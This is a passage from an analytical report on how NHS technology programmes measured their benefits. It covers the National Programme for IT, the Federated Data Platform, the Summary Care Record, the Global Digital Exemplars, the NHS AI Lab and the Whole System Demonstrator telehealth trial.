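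Finally, the forecast left out the future costs and benefits of Lorenzo, a care records system for the North, Midlands and East, because the Department was renegotiating the contract with its supplier, CSC. The statement disclosed this omission. Together with a cut in the number of systems planned elsewhere, the omission helped reduce the estimated total cost from £11.4 billion in 2011 to £9.8 billion. Nobody could say whether including Lorenzo's future costs and benefits would have increased the surplus or eliminated it. The effect of a dispute with Fujitsu, a supplier whose £896 million contract the Department had ended in 2008, was also uncertain, because either side might have had to pay the other.

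### How small a shortfall removes the surplus

The lifetime surplus depends on benefits that had not yet arrived, so the useful calculation is how far they could fall short before it disappeared:

Surplus = £10,689m − £9,784m = £905m

Future benefits = £10,689m − £3,657m = £7,032m

Shortfall that removes the surplus = 905 ÷ 7,032 = 13%

A 13% shortfall is small for a programme whose benefits had so far covered half its costs. A 30% shortfall in the benefits from care records for the North, Midlands and East alone would have the same effect, if everything else arrived as planned. The auditors noted that earlier revisions of the estimates had often moved the expected benefits further into the future, mainly because of late deployment.

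The 13% figure is slightly pessimistic because it assumes that costs stay the same. The Department did not pay suppliers until trusts confirmed that a system worked, so a system that never arrived would also save some money. If future costs and benefits fell in the same proportion, the programme could lose about 20% of both before the surplus disappeared. The £7.3 billion already spent could not be recovered, so the decision whether to continue depended on the remaining £2.5 billion of spending, which was forecast to bring £7.0 billion of benefits. Those benefits could fall by almost two-thirds and still exceed the further spending. The programme as a whole may well have been a poor investment while finishing it was a good one, and a single lifetime ratio does not distinguish between the two.

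### Correcting for optimism

The officials responsible for each programme told the auditors that they had kept optimism bias in mind, and the Department relied on their judgement instead of applying a systematic discount. This had some merit, since a uniform discount would have treated the nearly complete broadband network like the barely started prescription service. But these officials were also responsible for delivering the benefits, and they applied their caution to the value of each unit, when the larger risk was that the systems would arrive late or not at all.

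The Treasury's *Green Book* offers a mechanical alternative, the percentage cut described earlier. When officials base that cut on their own organisation's past errors, it is close to a simple form of *reference class forecasting*, which predicts a project's result from the results of similar finished projects instead of from its own plan. The method draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people planning a project think about the steps they intend to take and overlook the many ways in which such projects usually go wrong. Bent Flyvbjerg, whose work on public works was discussed earlier, turned this idea into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a class of comparable finished projects, works out what share of its forecast each one achieved, ranks the shares, and reads off how likely the new project is to reach a given level.

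Suppose ten hypothetical finished health IT projects had achieved 20%, 30%, 45%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 75%, 85%, 95% and 110% of their forecast benefits. The average is 64%. Scaling the National Programme's £7.0 billion of future benefits by that average would cut them to £4.5 billion and turn its lifetime surplus of £0.9 billion into a loss of £1.6 billion. The full distribution also suggests how likely the programme was to break even. It needed 87% of its future benefits to do so, and only two of the ten projects did that well, which suggests a chance of about one in five.

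The correction depends on which past projects are used for comparison. A team that wants approval can choose flattering ones, and a new technology has few predecessors. The correction can also go too far. A forecaster who has already used the lowest value for every input, as with the text-message reminders, should not take off another 36% derived from less careful forecasts. A more practical obstacle is that, while cost overruns appear in the accounts, a benefit shortfall is documented only if someone recorded the original forecast and later measured the result. By failing to set a comprehensive baseline, the Department lost its own comparison and deprived later NHS projects of the largest example they could have had.

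### Counting the benefits of the Federated Data Platform

The NHS's next large national system is the Federated Data Platform, software that brings together information from separate hospital systems so that staff can schedule operations, check waiting lists and plan discharges. NHS England, the health service's national body, awarded the contract in November 2023 to a group of companies led by Palantir, an American data firm. The contract began in March 2024 with an initial term of three years (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). The government had until December 2026 to decide whether to extend it, so good benefit figures mattered to everyone who wanted it to continue.

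This time there was a financial forecast to compare results with. The *Federated Data Platform AOA Summary*, an official assessment of the purchase, forecasts £304.9 million of cash-releasing benefits, £282.3 million of non-cash-releasing benefits and £189.6 million of benefits to society, with a benefit-cost ratio of 4.92. According to HSJ's *FDP benefits were overestimated by £1.7bn*, the government later lowered a long-term estimate that NHS England had given a year before. NHS England reports its quarterly results in patients, records and days, not pounds, so a reader cannot use them to tell how much of the forecast benefit has been achieved.

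The best-known result is the number of extra patients who have had operations. NHS England's *Methods for the published uptake and benefits information* gives the formula for each trust:

Additional patients = patients treated since adoption − (average per week before adoption × weeks since adoption)

If a hospital treated 200 patients a week before it adopted the software and 21,000 over the next 100 weeks, the formula gives 1,000 additional patients. It would give the same answer if the increase came from a new operating theatre, more surgeons or recovery from a bad year. The formula measures the tracked change described in the first section and does not estimate how many patients the hospital would have treated without the software. One advantage over the National Programme's method is that it uses figures trusts already submit, so it does not depend on who chooses to reply, and it counts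 trusts that treated fewer patients than before as negative numbers.

NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026) puts the total at 111,589 by the end of March 2026. NHS England released a breakdown by trust for December 2025, when the total was about 110,600, only after a freedom of information request (*Request under the Freedom of Information Act 2000*, 2026). Of 41 trusts, 13 had treated fewer patients than their earlier average implied, and five accounted for 61% of the total. This variation suggests that local circumstances matter a great deal, though the trusts had also used the software for different lengths of time.

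A running total can also hide a change of pace. The total stood at 74,996 in March 2025, according to Gloucestershire Hospitals' *NHS Federated Data Platform*. It grew by about 35,000 over the next nine months, but by only about 1,500 in the three months after that. Revisions to the underlying data, or a change in which trusts NHS England included, may explain part of the slowdown. This is hard to check because each revision overwrites the old data, and NHS England could no longer supply the breakdown behind the total it first published for December.

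Other results are counts of what staff did with the software. By March 2026, staff had used it to review 4.7 million waiting-list records and remove 993,477 people from the lists. Removing people who have died, moved away or already had treatment is useful, but trusts did this before they had the software. NHS England has no record of how often, so the counts cannot show how many removals would not have happened without it. One trust, Chelsea and Westminster, made 84% of the requests to remove patients from outpatient lists. The published measures also leave out patients removed by mistake, the obvious way the tool could do harm.

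NHS England counts a trust as realising benefits if it uses a product and contributes to at least one of that product's measures, so almost any use of the software can make a trust count as a success. In the December breakdown, 37 trusts had asked to remove patients from inpatient lists, two of them only once. In March, NHS England listed the same number of trusts as realising benefits from this part of the software.

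### The same tool with a comparison group

OPTICA, a discharge-planning tool on the platform, shows how much the missing counterfactual can matter. NHS England reports that after trusts adopted it, patients who had been in hospital for more than a week spent 13.58% fewer days there after they were fit to leave. The calculation compares the year before adoption with the most recent year, but it sets the adoption date three months after the tool goes live, so the "before" year includes three months in which staff were already using OPTICA. The comparison overstates the improvement if those months were chaotic and understates it if the tool was already helping.

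The Health Foundation, a British health charity, compared trusts that used OPTICA with trusts that did not. *Jennifer Dixon to Ed Humpherson*, a letter from the charity's chief executive to the statistics regulator, reported no meaningful difference in the level or trend of discharge delays. Trusts with OPTICA had been improving gradually before they adopted it and continued to do so at about the same rate.

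The Health Foundation also looked at South Tyneside and Sunderland, a trust that NHS England had presented as a success. NHS England's *Digital technology supporting faster discharge in the North East* credits the trust with a 37% fall in delays for long-stay patients between February 2023 and February 2024, a period that ended about two months after the trust's official adoption date. The charity found that the trust's performance became markedly worse after adoption.

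Trusts chose whether to adopt OPTICA, so adopters may differ from other trusts in ways that hide a real gain. Dixon adds that staff may value the tool for other reasons. Even so, the before-and-after figure of 13.58% and the comparison between trusts, which found no gain, cannot both describe the tool's effect. The comparison is the better guide because it removes improvements that were happening everywhere.

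The evidence for the operating-theatre software is better, at least at one hospital. According to NHS England's *Measuring the impact*, researchers at Imperial College London found that Chelsea and Westminster used its theatres 5.7% more in 2022 than, by their estimate, it would have without the platform. But the hospital was an early adopter and has one of the largest gains in the breakdown, so its result probably does not apply to the 13 trusts below their baselines.

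On 6 June 2026 NHS England added a sentence to its methods page saying that it could not draw conclusions about cause and effect. Three days later the health minister Preet Kaur Gill (2026), in *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament, credited the Federated Data Platform, at least in part, with operations for more than 100,000 additional patients. Gloucestershire Hospitals had gone further and told its patients that the extra operations happened "thanks to" the platform. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* (2026) records NHS England's reply that its earlier description had never claimed to show causation. That is true of the methods page, but few people who see the headline number read it. After the regulator's inquiry, NHS England agreed to put the warning on the main page, publish trust-level figures regularly and consider comparisons with other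 trusts.

NHS England also commissioned an independent evaluation, which it describes in *Evaluation* as separate from its own work on "driving the realisation" of benefits. Imperial College London's *The NHS Federated Data Platform Evaluation Strategy* (2026) sets out a plan that addresses many of the auditors' 2013 complaints. For each trust, the team will estimate the trend before adoption and test whether the level or slope changed afterwards, a method called *interrupted time series*. An improvement already under way, like the one in the OPTICA trusts, would then not count as a benefit. Where data allow, the team will also compare adopting trusts with matched trusts that lack the product. It will settle its methods before looking at outcomes, deliberately include trusts where roll-out was slow, and report staff time separately as non-cash-releasing.

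The plan has limits, which the Imperial team mostly acknowledges. It cannot rule out the effects of other changes that coincided with adoption, and it depends on NHS England for data. NHS England, the client, will also invite the people interviewed about unintended effects, which gives it some influence over who describes the problems.

The timing is harder to fix. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the government would keep the contract until 2029 and open a new tender in late 2027. Imperial's final report is due in April 2029. Unless the team publishes interim results, by then ministers will have extended the contract and officials will have specified its replacement using the before-and-after figures.

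## Independent evaluators inside three NHS programmes

Academics had worked inside NHS technology programmes before the Imperial College team began evaluating the Federated Data Platform. Trisha Greenhalgh, then at University College London, led a team that studied the Summary Care Record, the National Programme for IT's short record for urgent care, from its first year. Researchers led from the University of Edinburgh later evaluated two other programmes. The Global Digital Exemplars programme, which began in 2017, paid selected hospitals to reach an international standard in their use of computers, and the NHS AI Lab supported the development and testing of AI tools from 2019 to 2024. These academics did not have to deliver the benefits, so they had less reason than officials to want a good result. But they relied on the programmes for access and data, and both Edinburgh evaluations began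 after the programmes had started.

### What politicians promised and what staff used

The Summary Care Record was meant to cover 50 million people. Greenhalgh's lecture slides, *Benefits realisation?*, describe how differently people saw it. Politicians expected shorter consultations, fewer unnecessary admissions and more efficient public spending. Clinicians hoped for better care outside office hours, but foresaw extra work and a threat to confidentiality. The suppliers needed a return on their investment. Patients were also going to read their records at home through linked software called HealthSpace, until civil servants judged it "high risk" and separated it from the programme.

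Greenhalgh, Stramer and colleagues (2008) studied the programme's first year in *Introduction of shared electronic records*. They interviewed 250 staff at four early sites, spent 1,500 hours watching people work and spoke to 170 patients and carers. They described the programme's fortunes as mixed. According to later figures in the slides, 22% of patients at participating sites had a record, and staff opened an average of one in five available records. One doctor looked at the record almost every time, while others never had, despite a lot of training. Use was especially low in hospitals.

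Based on these figures, 22 of every 100 patients who came for care at participating sites would have a record, and staff would open about four of those records. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures may not describe the same patients.

The team also analysed 235 examples of what happened when someone might have used the record. In one, a hospital pharmacist was attending a newly admitted patient who was too drowsy to consent. The software had an emergency override, but in that hospital only doctors could use it. A log would show only that nobody had opened the record, and a manager reading it might order more training. The observer could see that the hospital needed to change who could use the override.

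The programme judged progress partly by the number of records created by a target date, whether or not anyone opened them. In *Why Do Evaluations of eHealth Programs Fail?* (2010), Greenhalgh and Russell explain that these milestones were sometimes counterproductive because local teams had to press ahead before clinicians and patients were ready, which could provoke strong resistance. The evaluators advised officials to let each area negotiate its own milestones, but policymakers took little notice at a time when critics were treating missed milestones as evidence of failure.

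Here the pressure on the evaluation came from opponents as well as supporters. Officials would have seemed to be hiding a failure if they had relaxed a target, so both sides had a reason to keep a measure that the evaluators thought was harmful.

### Evaluation as social practice

Greenhalgh and Russell wrote their article in reply to three papers in *PLoS Medicine* that had recommended a scientific approach to evaluating health IT. They call that approach "positivist". It assumes that evaluators can define goals and outcomes precisely, separate facts from values, and find causal relationships that hold elsewhere. They proposed instead treating evaluation as a *social practice*, in which evaluators study how different groups understand a programme, who has the power to define success, and how their own values and relationships affect what they find.

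Their objections to the scientific approach draw on Kushner, a writer on evaluation, and they illustrate each with an example from the Summary Care Record. The programme had no agreed goal to measure against, since some civil liberties campaigners saw it as state intrusion. Its intended outcomes changed, for example when HealthSpace was dropped from the plan. The team counted 56 factors that could come between the software and any result, including training, physical space and the need to ask for consent. Some things that mattered were hard to express as outcomes, such as whether colleagues thought it acceptable to leave a computer logged on over lunch.

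Their last objection bears most directly on benefits realisation. A programme that learns something and changes course will fail by its original targets, as the argument over milestones showed. This is a drawback of fixing a benefits register at the start. But a programme that can revise its goals when it learns something can also revise them because it is failing, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which has happened. A dated record of each change and the reason for it would help.

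Greenhalgh and Russell offer ten principles for evaluators. They suggest an advisory group that represents many interests and has an independent chair. They say a sponsor who pays for an evaluation gains no special claim on it and no exemption from its scrutiny, and that the design should adapt to what the researchers find. The tenth principle is to document systematically any attempts by stakeholders to redraw the evaluation's boundaries, influence its methods, contest its findings, amend its language, modify its conclusions, or delay or suppress publication.

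An evaluator could follow this advice by keeping a simple log of who asked for a change, when, on what grounds, and what happened next. Unlike the surveys of evaluators in the first section, which relied on memory, a log made at the time would let a reader judge whether a requested change had corrected an error or softened an unwelcome result. Evaluators using any method could keep one, including statisticians running trials. The likely obstacle is that an evaluator who publishes such a log may worry about winning the next contract.

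### The case for a trial

One of the papers Greenhalgh and Russell were answering, by Catwell and Sheikh, argued that health information systems need evaluating "with the same rigor as a new drug or treatment program". They warned that otherwise social, economic and political circumstances might determine what the health service bought next. The argument is strong wherever officials need good news, because a randomised trial takes the choice of comparison away from people with a stake in the answer.

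Another paper in the series recommended a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every site eventually receives the system, but at different times, and the sites still waiting serve as the comparison. Suppose 12 hospitals are getting a new prescribing system, four at a time. In the first six months, prescribing errors fall from 50 to 40 per 1,000 prescriptions at the first four hospitals, and from 50 to 46 at the eight still waiting. The system would account for 6 of the 10 fewer errors per 1,000 at the first four. Drawing lots for the order stops the keenest hospitals from going first. The design suits national programmes because suppliers can rarely install a system everywhere at once.

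Greenhalgh and Russell replied persuasively that the researchers whose study the series had held up as a model of this design had later abandoned it for a largely qualitative case study. Those researchers had found it impossible to set up anything like a controlled experiment in a complex and heavily politicised setting.

That evidence is about large programmes, and it doesn't show that trials of health IT are impossible in general. The reviews of clinical decision support described in the first section drew on well over 100 controlled trials, mostly of software with a limited job, such as prompting a doctor about a drug dose. A trial seems to be feasible if someone can keep the system reasonably stable and decide who gets it first. Neither was possible with the Summary Care Record, but both could be possible with many AI tools.

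Evaluation as social practice has its own weakness, since it does not estimate the size of an effect. A minister deciding whether to keep paying for the record needs to know whether it prevents errors, and even a rich account of what different groups believe cannot show that. Greenhalgh and Russell do not reject numbers, and their team's most useful findings for the minister are the two figures, 22% and one in five.

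Working closely with stakeholders may also bias an evaluation in the sponsor's favour. In the survey of British commissioned research, reports were most likely to support the policy when researchers and officials had worked out the questions together. Greenhalgh and Russell would involve patients and critics as well as the sponsor, which should help if the patients and critics have the time and standing to influence the work.

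Trials and observation can correct each other's mistakes. Suppose that opening patients' Summary Care Records prevents a prescribing error for 5 in every 100 of them. If staff open the records of only 4.4% of patients, the programme prevents about 22 errors per 10,000 patients. A trial comparing all patients at sites with and without the record could easily miss so small a difference, and officials might conclude that the record was useless. Observation would show that staff rarely opened it, but could not establish how many errors opening it prevents.

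The two sides disagreed less than their labels suggest. Greenhalgh and Russell accept that scientific evaluation suits some systems, and Lilford and colleagues, whom they criticise, recommended combining qualitative and quantitative methods. Lilford and colleagues also proposed that practitioners and policymakers carry out *formative* evaluation, which aims to improve a programme while it is running, and that impartial outsiders carry out *summative* evaluation, which judges its results.

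### Paying hospitals to report benefits

The Global Digital Exemplar programme nearly reversed this division. It followed a 2016 review by the American physician Robert Wachter, who advised the government to concentrate its limited money on hospitals that already used computers well. These Exemplars would pass on what they learned to partner organisations called Fast Followers. NHS England put £302 million into 51 organisations. A general hospital trust received £10 million as an Exemplar or £5 million as a Fast Follower, and had to match it from its own budget.

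Each organisation wrote a Statement of Planned Benefits before it started, and NHS England tied the release of funds to milestones and benefits reporting. National managers collected the reports partly to justify future investment to the Treasury. NHS England also commissioned a formative evaluation from the Edinburgh team. In their study plan, *Formative independent evaluation of a digital change programme* (2020), Cresswell, Sheikh and colleagues said they would avoid duplicating the programme's own monitoring of outcomes. They also warned that a qualitative study could provide only limited insight into those outcomes and might not separate the programme's effects from those of other changes.

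As a result, the hospitals produced the outcome figures while their funding depended on reporting them, and the independent evaluators mainly studied how the programme worked. The evaluators' 36 case studies all covered participating organisations, so they did not provide a comparison with non-participants either.

The evaluators' final report, *Beginning a joint digitally enabled transformation and learning journey* (Williams and Cresswell, 2021), drew on 628 interviews. It found broad agreement that hospitals should show what they had done with public money, but many hospitals found the reporting burdensome. They already reported to their own boards and to national bodies, with different contents and deadlines. One Exemplar staff member thought that the paperwork, including benefits reporting, had "almost outweighed the amount of work on projects". Partway through, the programme replaced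 its spreadsheet with an automated tool, which meant moving data and retraining staff.

Another member of staff, who called the process very bureaucratic, doubted that hospitals would have reported as rigorously without the link to funding. The National Programme for IT had left reporting voluntary, and few trusts sent much information. Paying for reports produces more of them but does not make the figures more accurate.

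Much of the trouble came from using one set of reports for two purposes. National managers wanted totals for productivity and quality of care that would persuade the Treasury. Hospitals wanted to know whether a particular service had improved, and often valued changes they could describe but not easily count. The financial figures also had different meanings, because the reports combined cash-releasing benefits, non-cash-releasing benefits and benefits to the public.

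The programme was not unusual in this respect. *Digital transformation and the politics of benefits realization management* (Casey, Ivory and colleagues, 2026) reports, from observations and interviews at several NHS sites, that power and institutional tensions could redirect or sideline benefits management.

### What the Exemplars gained

Many participating hospitals installed or upgraded electronic records, and most were on track to reach their targets despite delays caused by the pandemic. Sharing experience saved time. A clinical leader at a Fast Follower said that after a two-hour session with its partner, the hospital did in one year what had taken the partner five. The programme required each organisation to appoint a senior clinician to lead its digital work, and evaluators found that this helped to involve doctors and interest the board. Some hospitals lagged because suppliers delivered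 late, finances worsened or they could not recruit the right people.

Another Fast Follower reported 16 fewer cardiac arrests over four months after installing a patient-monitoring system, and a fall in the death rate among intensive care patients from 64% to 54%. The system was a valuable purchase if it caused even part of this, but the figures come from a leader at the hospital and compare one short period with another. A death rate of 64% also suggests that the patients were few or exceptionally ill, so the rate could change considerably by chance.

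A large record system takes years to install and improve, so savings and better health may appear long after a programme of two to three and a half years has ended, too late for its reports. The pandemic also produced an unplanned benefit, because hospitals with better systems could adapt faster, for example by moving staff online. No benefits register written in 2017 would have included this, so in this case tracking probably understated what the hospitals gained.

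It is harder to establish how much of those gains the programme caused. Several hospitals said they had already planned the work. A member of staff at one said the money let it do things it would have done anyway, but at twice the speed. Suppose a record system brings benefits of £1 million a year, and the programme allowed a hospital to install it two years early. A report on the first five years would show £5 million. Without the programme, the hospital would have gained £3 million, so the programme contributed £2 million. Another hospital thought it would not have done the work at all without the programme. If its benefits were the same, the whole £5 million would count, so anyone calculating a national total has to treat the two hospitals differently.

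The programme's main target was also a proxy. NHS England used an international scale that rates hospitals from 0 to 7 by what their electronic records can do, and expected general hospital Exemplars to reach level 6. Williams and Cresswell point out that a hospital could reach the top level by installing software that tracks each drug from prescription to patient, yet lack the skills to use the data. A manager at one Exemplar complained that the hospital had to install such a system to meet the target, whether or not it was a priority.

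Williams and Cresswell concluded that the programme had "largely achieved what it set out to do". They disclosed that one member of their team had helped to select the Exemplars and had served on the group behind Wachter's review, and that the team was helping to run a related training scheme. Programme leaders also acted on the evaluators' advice during the work, as is intended in a formative evaluation, so the team was partly judging its own suggestions. The report's long account of complaints suggests that this closeness did not suppress criticism. The favourable verdict is still less secure than the criticism, because it rests largely on interviews with people whose organisations had won money and prestige.

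### The AI Lab's missing baselines

NHS England and the Department of Health and Social Care launched the AI Lab in 2019 to speed up the safe adoption of AI in health and care. A spending review later cut its budget from £250 million to £143.5 million. The Edinburgh team evaluated the Lab between March and December 2024, its final year, using 85 interviews and 1,021 documents. Cresswell and Williams (2026), in *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*, compare the results with those from the Exemplars and the earlier hospital records programme. They describe the AI Lab evaluation as largely retrospective. It produced useful lessons but gave managers little chance to act on them while the Lab was running.

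Because they started late, the evaluators also could not make up for missing baselines. One manager recalled that the original business case had promised a lot but had not led anyone to create baseline measures. Researchers can sometimes rebuild a baseline from routine data, such as the dates of scans and reports, but they cannot find out in 2024 how many minutes a radiologist spent on each scan in 2020 if nobody timed it.

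Cresswell and Williams found that all three programmes lacked good baselines. They had planned some quantitative analysis, but left it out of their comparison partly because they lacked meaningful baseline and comparative data. They also found that senior decision-makers paid limited attention to qualitative evidence. A programme that sets no baseline is therefore likely to end up with qualitative evidence, which its funders are least inclined to use.

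Ministers announced that progress was imminent, and managers then had to demonstrate it during the programme, before most outcomes could appear. They often measured inputs as a proxy, which may not predict the outcomes that matter. A policymaker interviewed about the AI Lab said that the people asking for evidence just wanted to measure something and "don't really care what it is". This is one person's view, but it fits the pattern Cresswell and Williams describe across the programmes.

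Their finding about timing is more encouraging. Hospitals had to reorganise their work on a large scale before anyone could measure a benefit from electronic records. Many of the Lab's tools had shorter routes to impact because they automated a task or helped with one decision. Cresswell and Williams base this on qualitative research and did not measure how long the benefits took to arrive. The finding is still plausible, since a tool that helps to read a scan can affect a patient's treatment the same day.

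The best-known financial result concerns a tool of this kind, software that helped clinicians make urgent treatment decisions. *Independently evaluating the impact of the NHS AI Lab*, published by Arden & GEM, the NHS body that did the economic analysis, estimates that it saved more than £44 million across 150,000 patients, or about £293 a patient. The project cost £1.25 million, so the estimated saving was about 35 times its cost.

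Even a much smaller saving would have repaid that project. But the analysts looked for savings among the more mature tools, where they could estimate benefits with confidence, so the result is weak evidence about the typical project. The estimated saving is also less than a third of the Lab's £143.5 million budget. A fair account of the whole Lab would include the tools that failed and its work on regulation and ethics, whose value is difficult to express in pounds.

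The publicity for the NHS AI Lab evaluation was more confident than the evaluators were. The Usher Institute's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab*, an announcement by the lead researchers' own department, refers to the Lab's "transformative impact". Computer Weekly's *Edinburgh University evaluation of NHS AI Lab finds early promise* quotes the report's statement that not all results were available and that the future value of the technologies was hard to predict.

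### Why only two of thirteen evaluations were trials

The Lab also paid for separate evaluations of individual tools through an award scheme worth more than £100 million. NHS England's *Planning and implementing real-world AI evaluations* reviews the evaluation plans for 13 tools that were ready for use at several sites. Independent evaluators had planned randomised trials for only two of them, both of which would randomise whole sites. For the other 11, they planned to compare results before and after the tool arrived, and some plans added a matched site without the tool.

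NHS England gives a technical reason for this. Suppliers retrain algorithms and change software, and a flexible study can accommodate the updates more easily than a trial. This is a real difficulty, because a trial of one version may provide little evidence about the next. But the other reasons were mostly about timing and control. Some sites already had the tool, and some projects did not want to delay its introduction. NHS England appointed the evaluators only after choosing the projects, when the suppliers had already settled their plans. This sometimes limited which sites the evaluators could study, how long they could collect data and whether they could randomise.

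The evaluations had strengths that a simple benefits report would lack. Some found accuracy that differed from the supplier's figures. Interviews and observation also helped the evaluators work out what had caused an improvement. For example, one tool that analysed brain scans to guide stroke treatment came on a platform that let radiologists view the scans remotely. Faster treatment might have come from the AI or from sharing the images, and the qualitative work allowed the evaluators to distinguish the two.

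NHS England now recommends allowing at least two years to evaluate a tool at several sites, including several months to measure the baseline and more time for staff to get used to the software. It also wants suppliers, evaluators and hospitals to plan the roll-out together. If AI tools produce results sooner than electronic record systems did, two years should be long enough to see many of them. Officials could then no longer say that the benefits would arrive only after the evaluation had ended, as they reasonably could with electronic records.

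## The telehealth trial whose headline results came first

A randomised trial provides the comparison group that most of the NHS programmes described so far lacked, but it does not determine who announces the results or in what order. In May 2008 the Department of Health launched the Whole System Demonstrator, a randomised trial of home-monitoring technology in Cornwall, Kent and the London borough of Newham. On 5 December 2011, six months before the first peer-reviewed paper appeared, the Department published six favourable percentages from the trial and announced a plan to bring the technology to three million people.

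### What the trial tested

*Telehealth* let patients with a long-term illness take readings at home and send them to a monitoring centre, where nurses followed protocols to respond to worrying ones. People with diabetes measured their blood glucose, people with heart failure weighed themselves, and people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, measured the oxygen in their blood. They took these readings up to five days a week and also answered questions about their symptoms. A parallel trial covered *telecare*, which uses sensors and alarms to help people with social care needs live safely at home.

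Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues (2012) explain in *Effect of telehealth on use of secondary care and mortality* that they randomised whole general practices because local organisations would probably not have accepted randomising individual patients. An algorithm kept the two groups similar in size, deprivation and rates of the three illnesses. The trial included 3,230 patients from 179 practices. Comparison patients received usual care for 12 months and could then have telehealth if they were still eligible.

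*The impact of telehealth on use of hospital care and mortality* (Steventon and Bardsley, 2012) describes the evaluation's five strands. The Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, used routine records to study hospital use and deaths. University teams studied quality of life, cost-effectiveness, the experiences of patients and staff, and the organisational side of introducing the equipment. All six December percentages concerned hospital use and deaths.

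### The headlines beside the paper

The percentages appeared in the Department of Health's *Whole System Demonstrator Programme* (2011), a short document of headline findings. The table compares them with the results that Steventon and colleagues published in June 2012. A statistically significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce.

| Outcome over 12 months | Headline | Telehealth against usual care, June 2012 |
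|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 45% lower | 4.6% against 8.3%; significant |
| Emergency admissions per person | 20% lower | 0.54 against 0.68; not significant after adjusting for patients' starting characteristics |
| Emergency department visits per person | 15% lower | 0.64 against 0.75; significant only after adjustment |
| Days in hospital per person | 14% lower | 4.87 against 5.68; significant |
| Planned admissions | 14% lower | Not significant |
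| Hospital costs at NHS tariff prices | 8% lower | £188 less per person; not significant |

The Department's figures were correct, but its list omitted the trial's main outcome, the share of patients admitted to hospital at least once. That share was 42.9% with telehealth and 48.2% without, a relative fall of about 11%. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall of 17.5%, and questioned whether the smaller one mattered clinically. Researchers name a main outcome in advance so that nobody can pick the most flattering result afterwards, and the Department's omission removed that protection.

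### Forty-five per cent, or 3.7 in a hundred

The mortality figure drew the most attention, and there are two correct ways to state it:

Absolute fall = 8.3% − 4.6% = 3.7 percentage points

Relative fall = 3.7 ÷ 8.3 = 45%

Among 1,000 patients like those in the trial, 83 would die within a year under usual care and 46 with telehealth, which is 37 fewer deaths, or one for every 27 patients monitored. If only 10 in every 1,000 patients would be expected to die, a 45% fall would prevent between four and five deaths for the same spending on equipment and nurses. The relative reduction helps in guessing what might happen in a group at different risk, but a buyer who pays for each patient needs the absolute reduction.

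The BMJ, the medical journal that published the paper, called the absolute reduction "rather less compelling" than the 45%. This understates the benefit, because preventing one death for every 27 patients in a single year would be a very good result, and the BMJ counted 59 lives saved in the trial. The stronger objection is that nobody knew how the equipment had saved them. In *Telehealth for long term conditions*, an editorial published with the paper, Car, Huckvale and Hermens (2012) wanted a plausible explanation, because without one other places would struggle to repeat the result. They thought the evidence did not justify a full-scale roll-out. Steventon, writing in Pulse, a magazine for GPs, added that other randomised trials of telehealth had found more deaths.

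Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference, but the two groups may have differed from the start. Staff who recruited patients often knew whether a practice would get telehealth, so they could have unintentionally approached healthier people in one group. The telehealth patients were about a year younger on average, and their hospital care had cost less in the 90 days before the trial (£427 against £506). These gaps are small, and the difference in deaths remained after adjustment for each patient's predicted risk of emergency admission. The researchers also tried to adjust for the full set of starting characteristics, but the statistical model did not produce a result. The fall in deaths may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than if the trial had randomised individual patients.

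### Whether telehealth saved money

The £188 saving could easily have arisen by chance. After adjustment, the researchers estimated a saving of £242 per person, with a confidence interval running from a saving of £629 to an extra cost of £228. The £188 figure also excluded the cost of the equipment and the nurses, which the economists later put at £1,847 per patient a year. Even if the £188 saving was real, it would have covered only about a tenth of that cost.

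The benefit would not necessarily have released cash either. Steventon and colleagues pointed out that hospitals could fill any freed beds with other patients. Those patients would gain from treatment, but the bill would stay the same. Many local NHS efficiency plans already assumed financial savings from telehealth, according to Steventon and Bardsley. Steventon wrote in Pulse that there was no firm evidence of savings "even if the cost of the intervention is reduced to zero".

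Another difficulty was that emergency admissions in the comparison group jumped from 0.13 per person in the three months before the trial to 0.18 in the three months after it began, and then the two groups began to converge. Usual care was unlikely to have caused such a sudden change, so the researchers suspected the recruitment process. Staff who visited patients at home may have found untreated problems and sent those without telehealth monitoring to hospital. Some patients may have become anxious when they learned they would have to wait a year for the equipment.

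The trial used its comparison group to estimate how many patients would have been admitted to hospital without telehealth. If joining the trial itself led to some of that group's admissions, the estimate was too high for ordinary practice, where patients aren't being recruited for research, and telehealth looked more effective than it would be there. When Steventon and colleagues left out the first three months, the difference in the share of patients admitted was no longer statistically significant. They did not conclude that telehealth had no effect, because recruitment may have had the same influence on both groups, and telehealth may have prevented the extra admissions in the group that received it.

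### What the later strands found

*Effect of telehealth on quality of life and psychological outcomes* (Cartwright, Hirani and colleagues, February 2013) reports a questionnaire survey of 1,573 of the trial's patients at the start, after four months and after a year. Telehealth patients did no better or worse than the others on quality of life, anxiety or depression. The differences were well below the smallest that the team had defined in advance as important. This was partly good news, because some clinicians had feared that home monitoring would burden or isolate patients. It also makes the fall in deaths harder to explain, because equipment that prevented so many deaths by keeping people healthier might also be expected to make them feel better.

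The cost-effectiveness paper followed in March 2013. In *Cost effectiveness of telehealth for patients with long term conditions*, Henderson, Knapp and colleagues estimated that telehealth cost £92,000 per QALY, about three times the £30,000 upper limit generally used by NICE, which assesses treatments for the NHS. They estimated an 11% chance that telehealth was good value at that limit.

The £92,000 per QALY is the ratio of two small differences between the groups, one in cost and one in health. Over the last three months of the trial, each telehealth patient used £241 less health and social care than the other patients, but the equipment and monitoring cost about £458, so telehealth patients cost more overall. They gained 0.012 more QALYs over the year, or a little over four days in full health. At £92,000 per QALY, that gain implies an extra cost of about £1,100 per patient after adjustment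 for differences between the groups.

The £92,000 figure depends on several assumptions. The economists had costs for only the final three months and multiplied them by four. They relied on 965 patients who reported their own use of services and were still answering questionnaires after a year, by which time 38% had dropped out. They used the prices the sites had paid for equipment and the staffing of monitoring centres that were handling only 50–60% of the planned number of patients.

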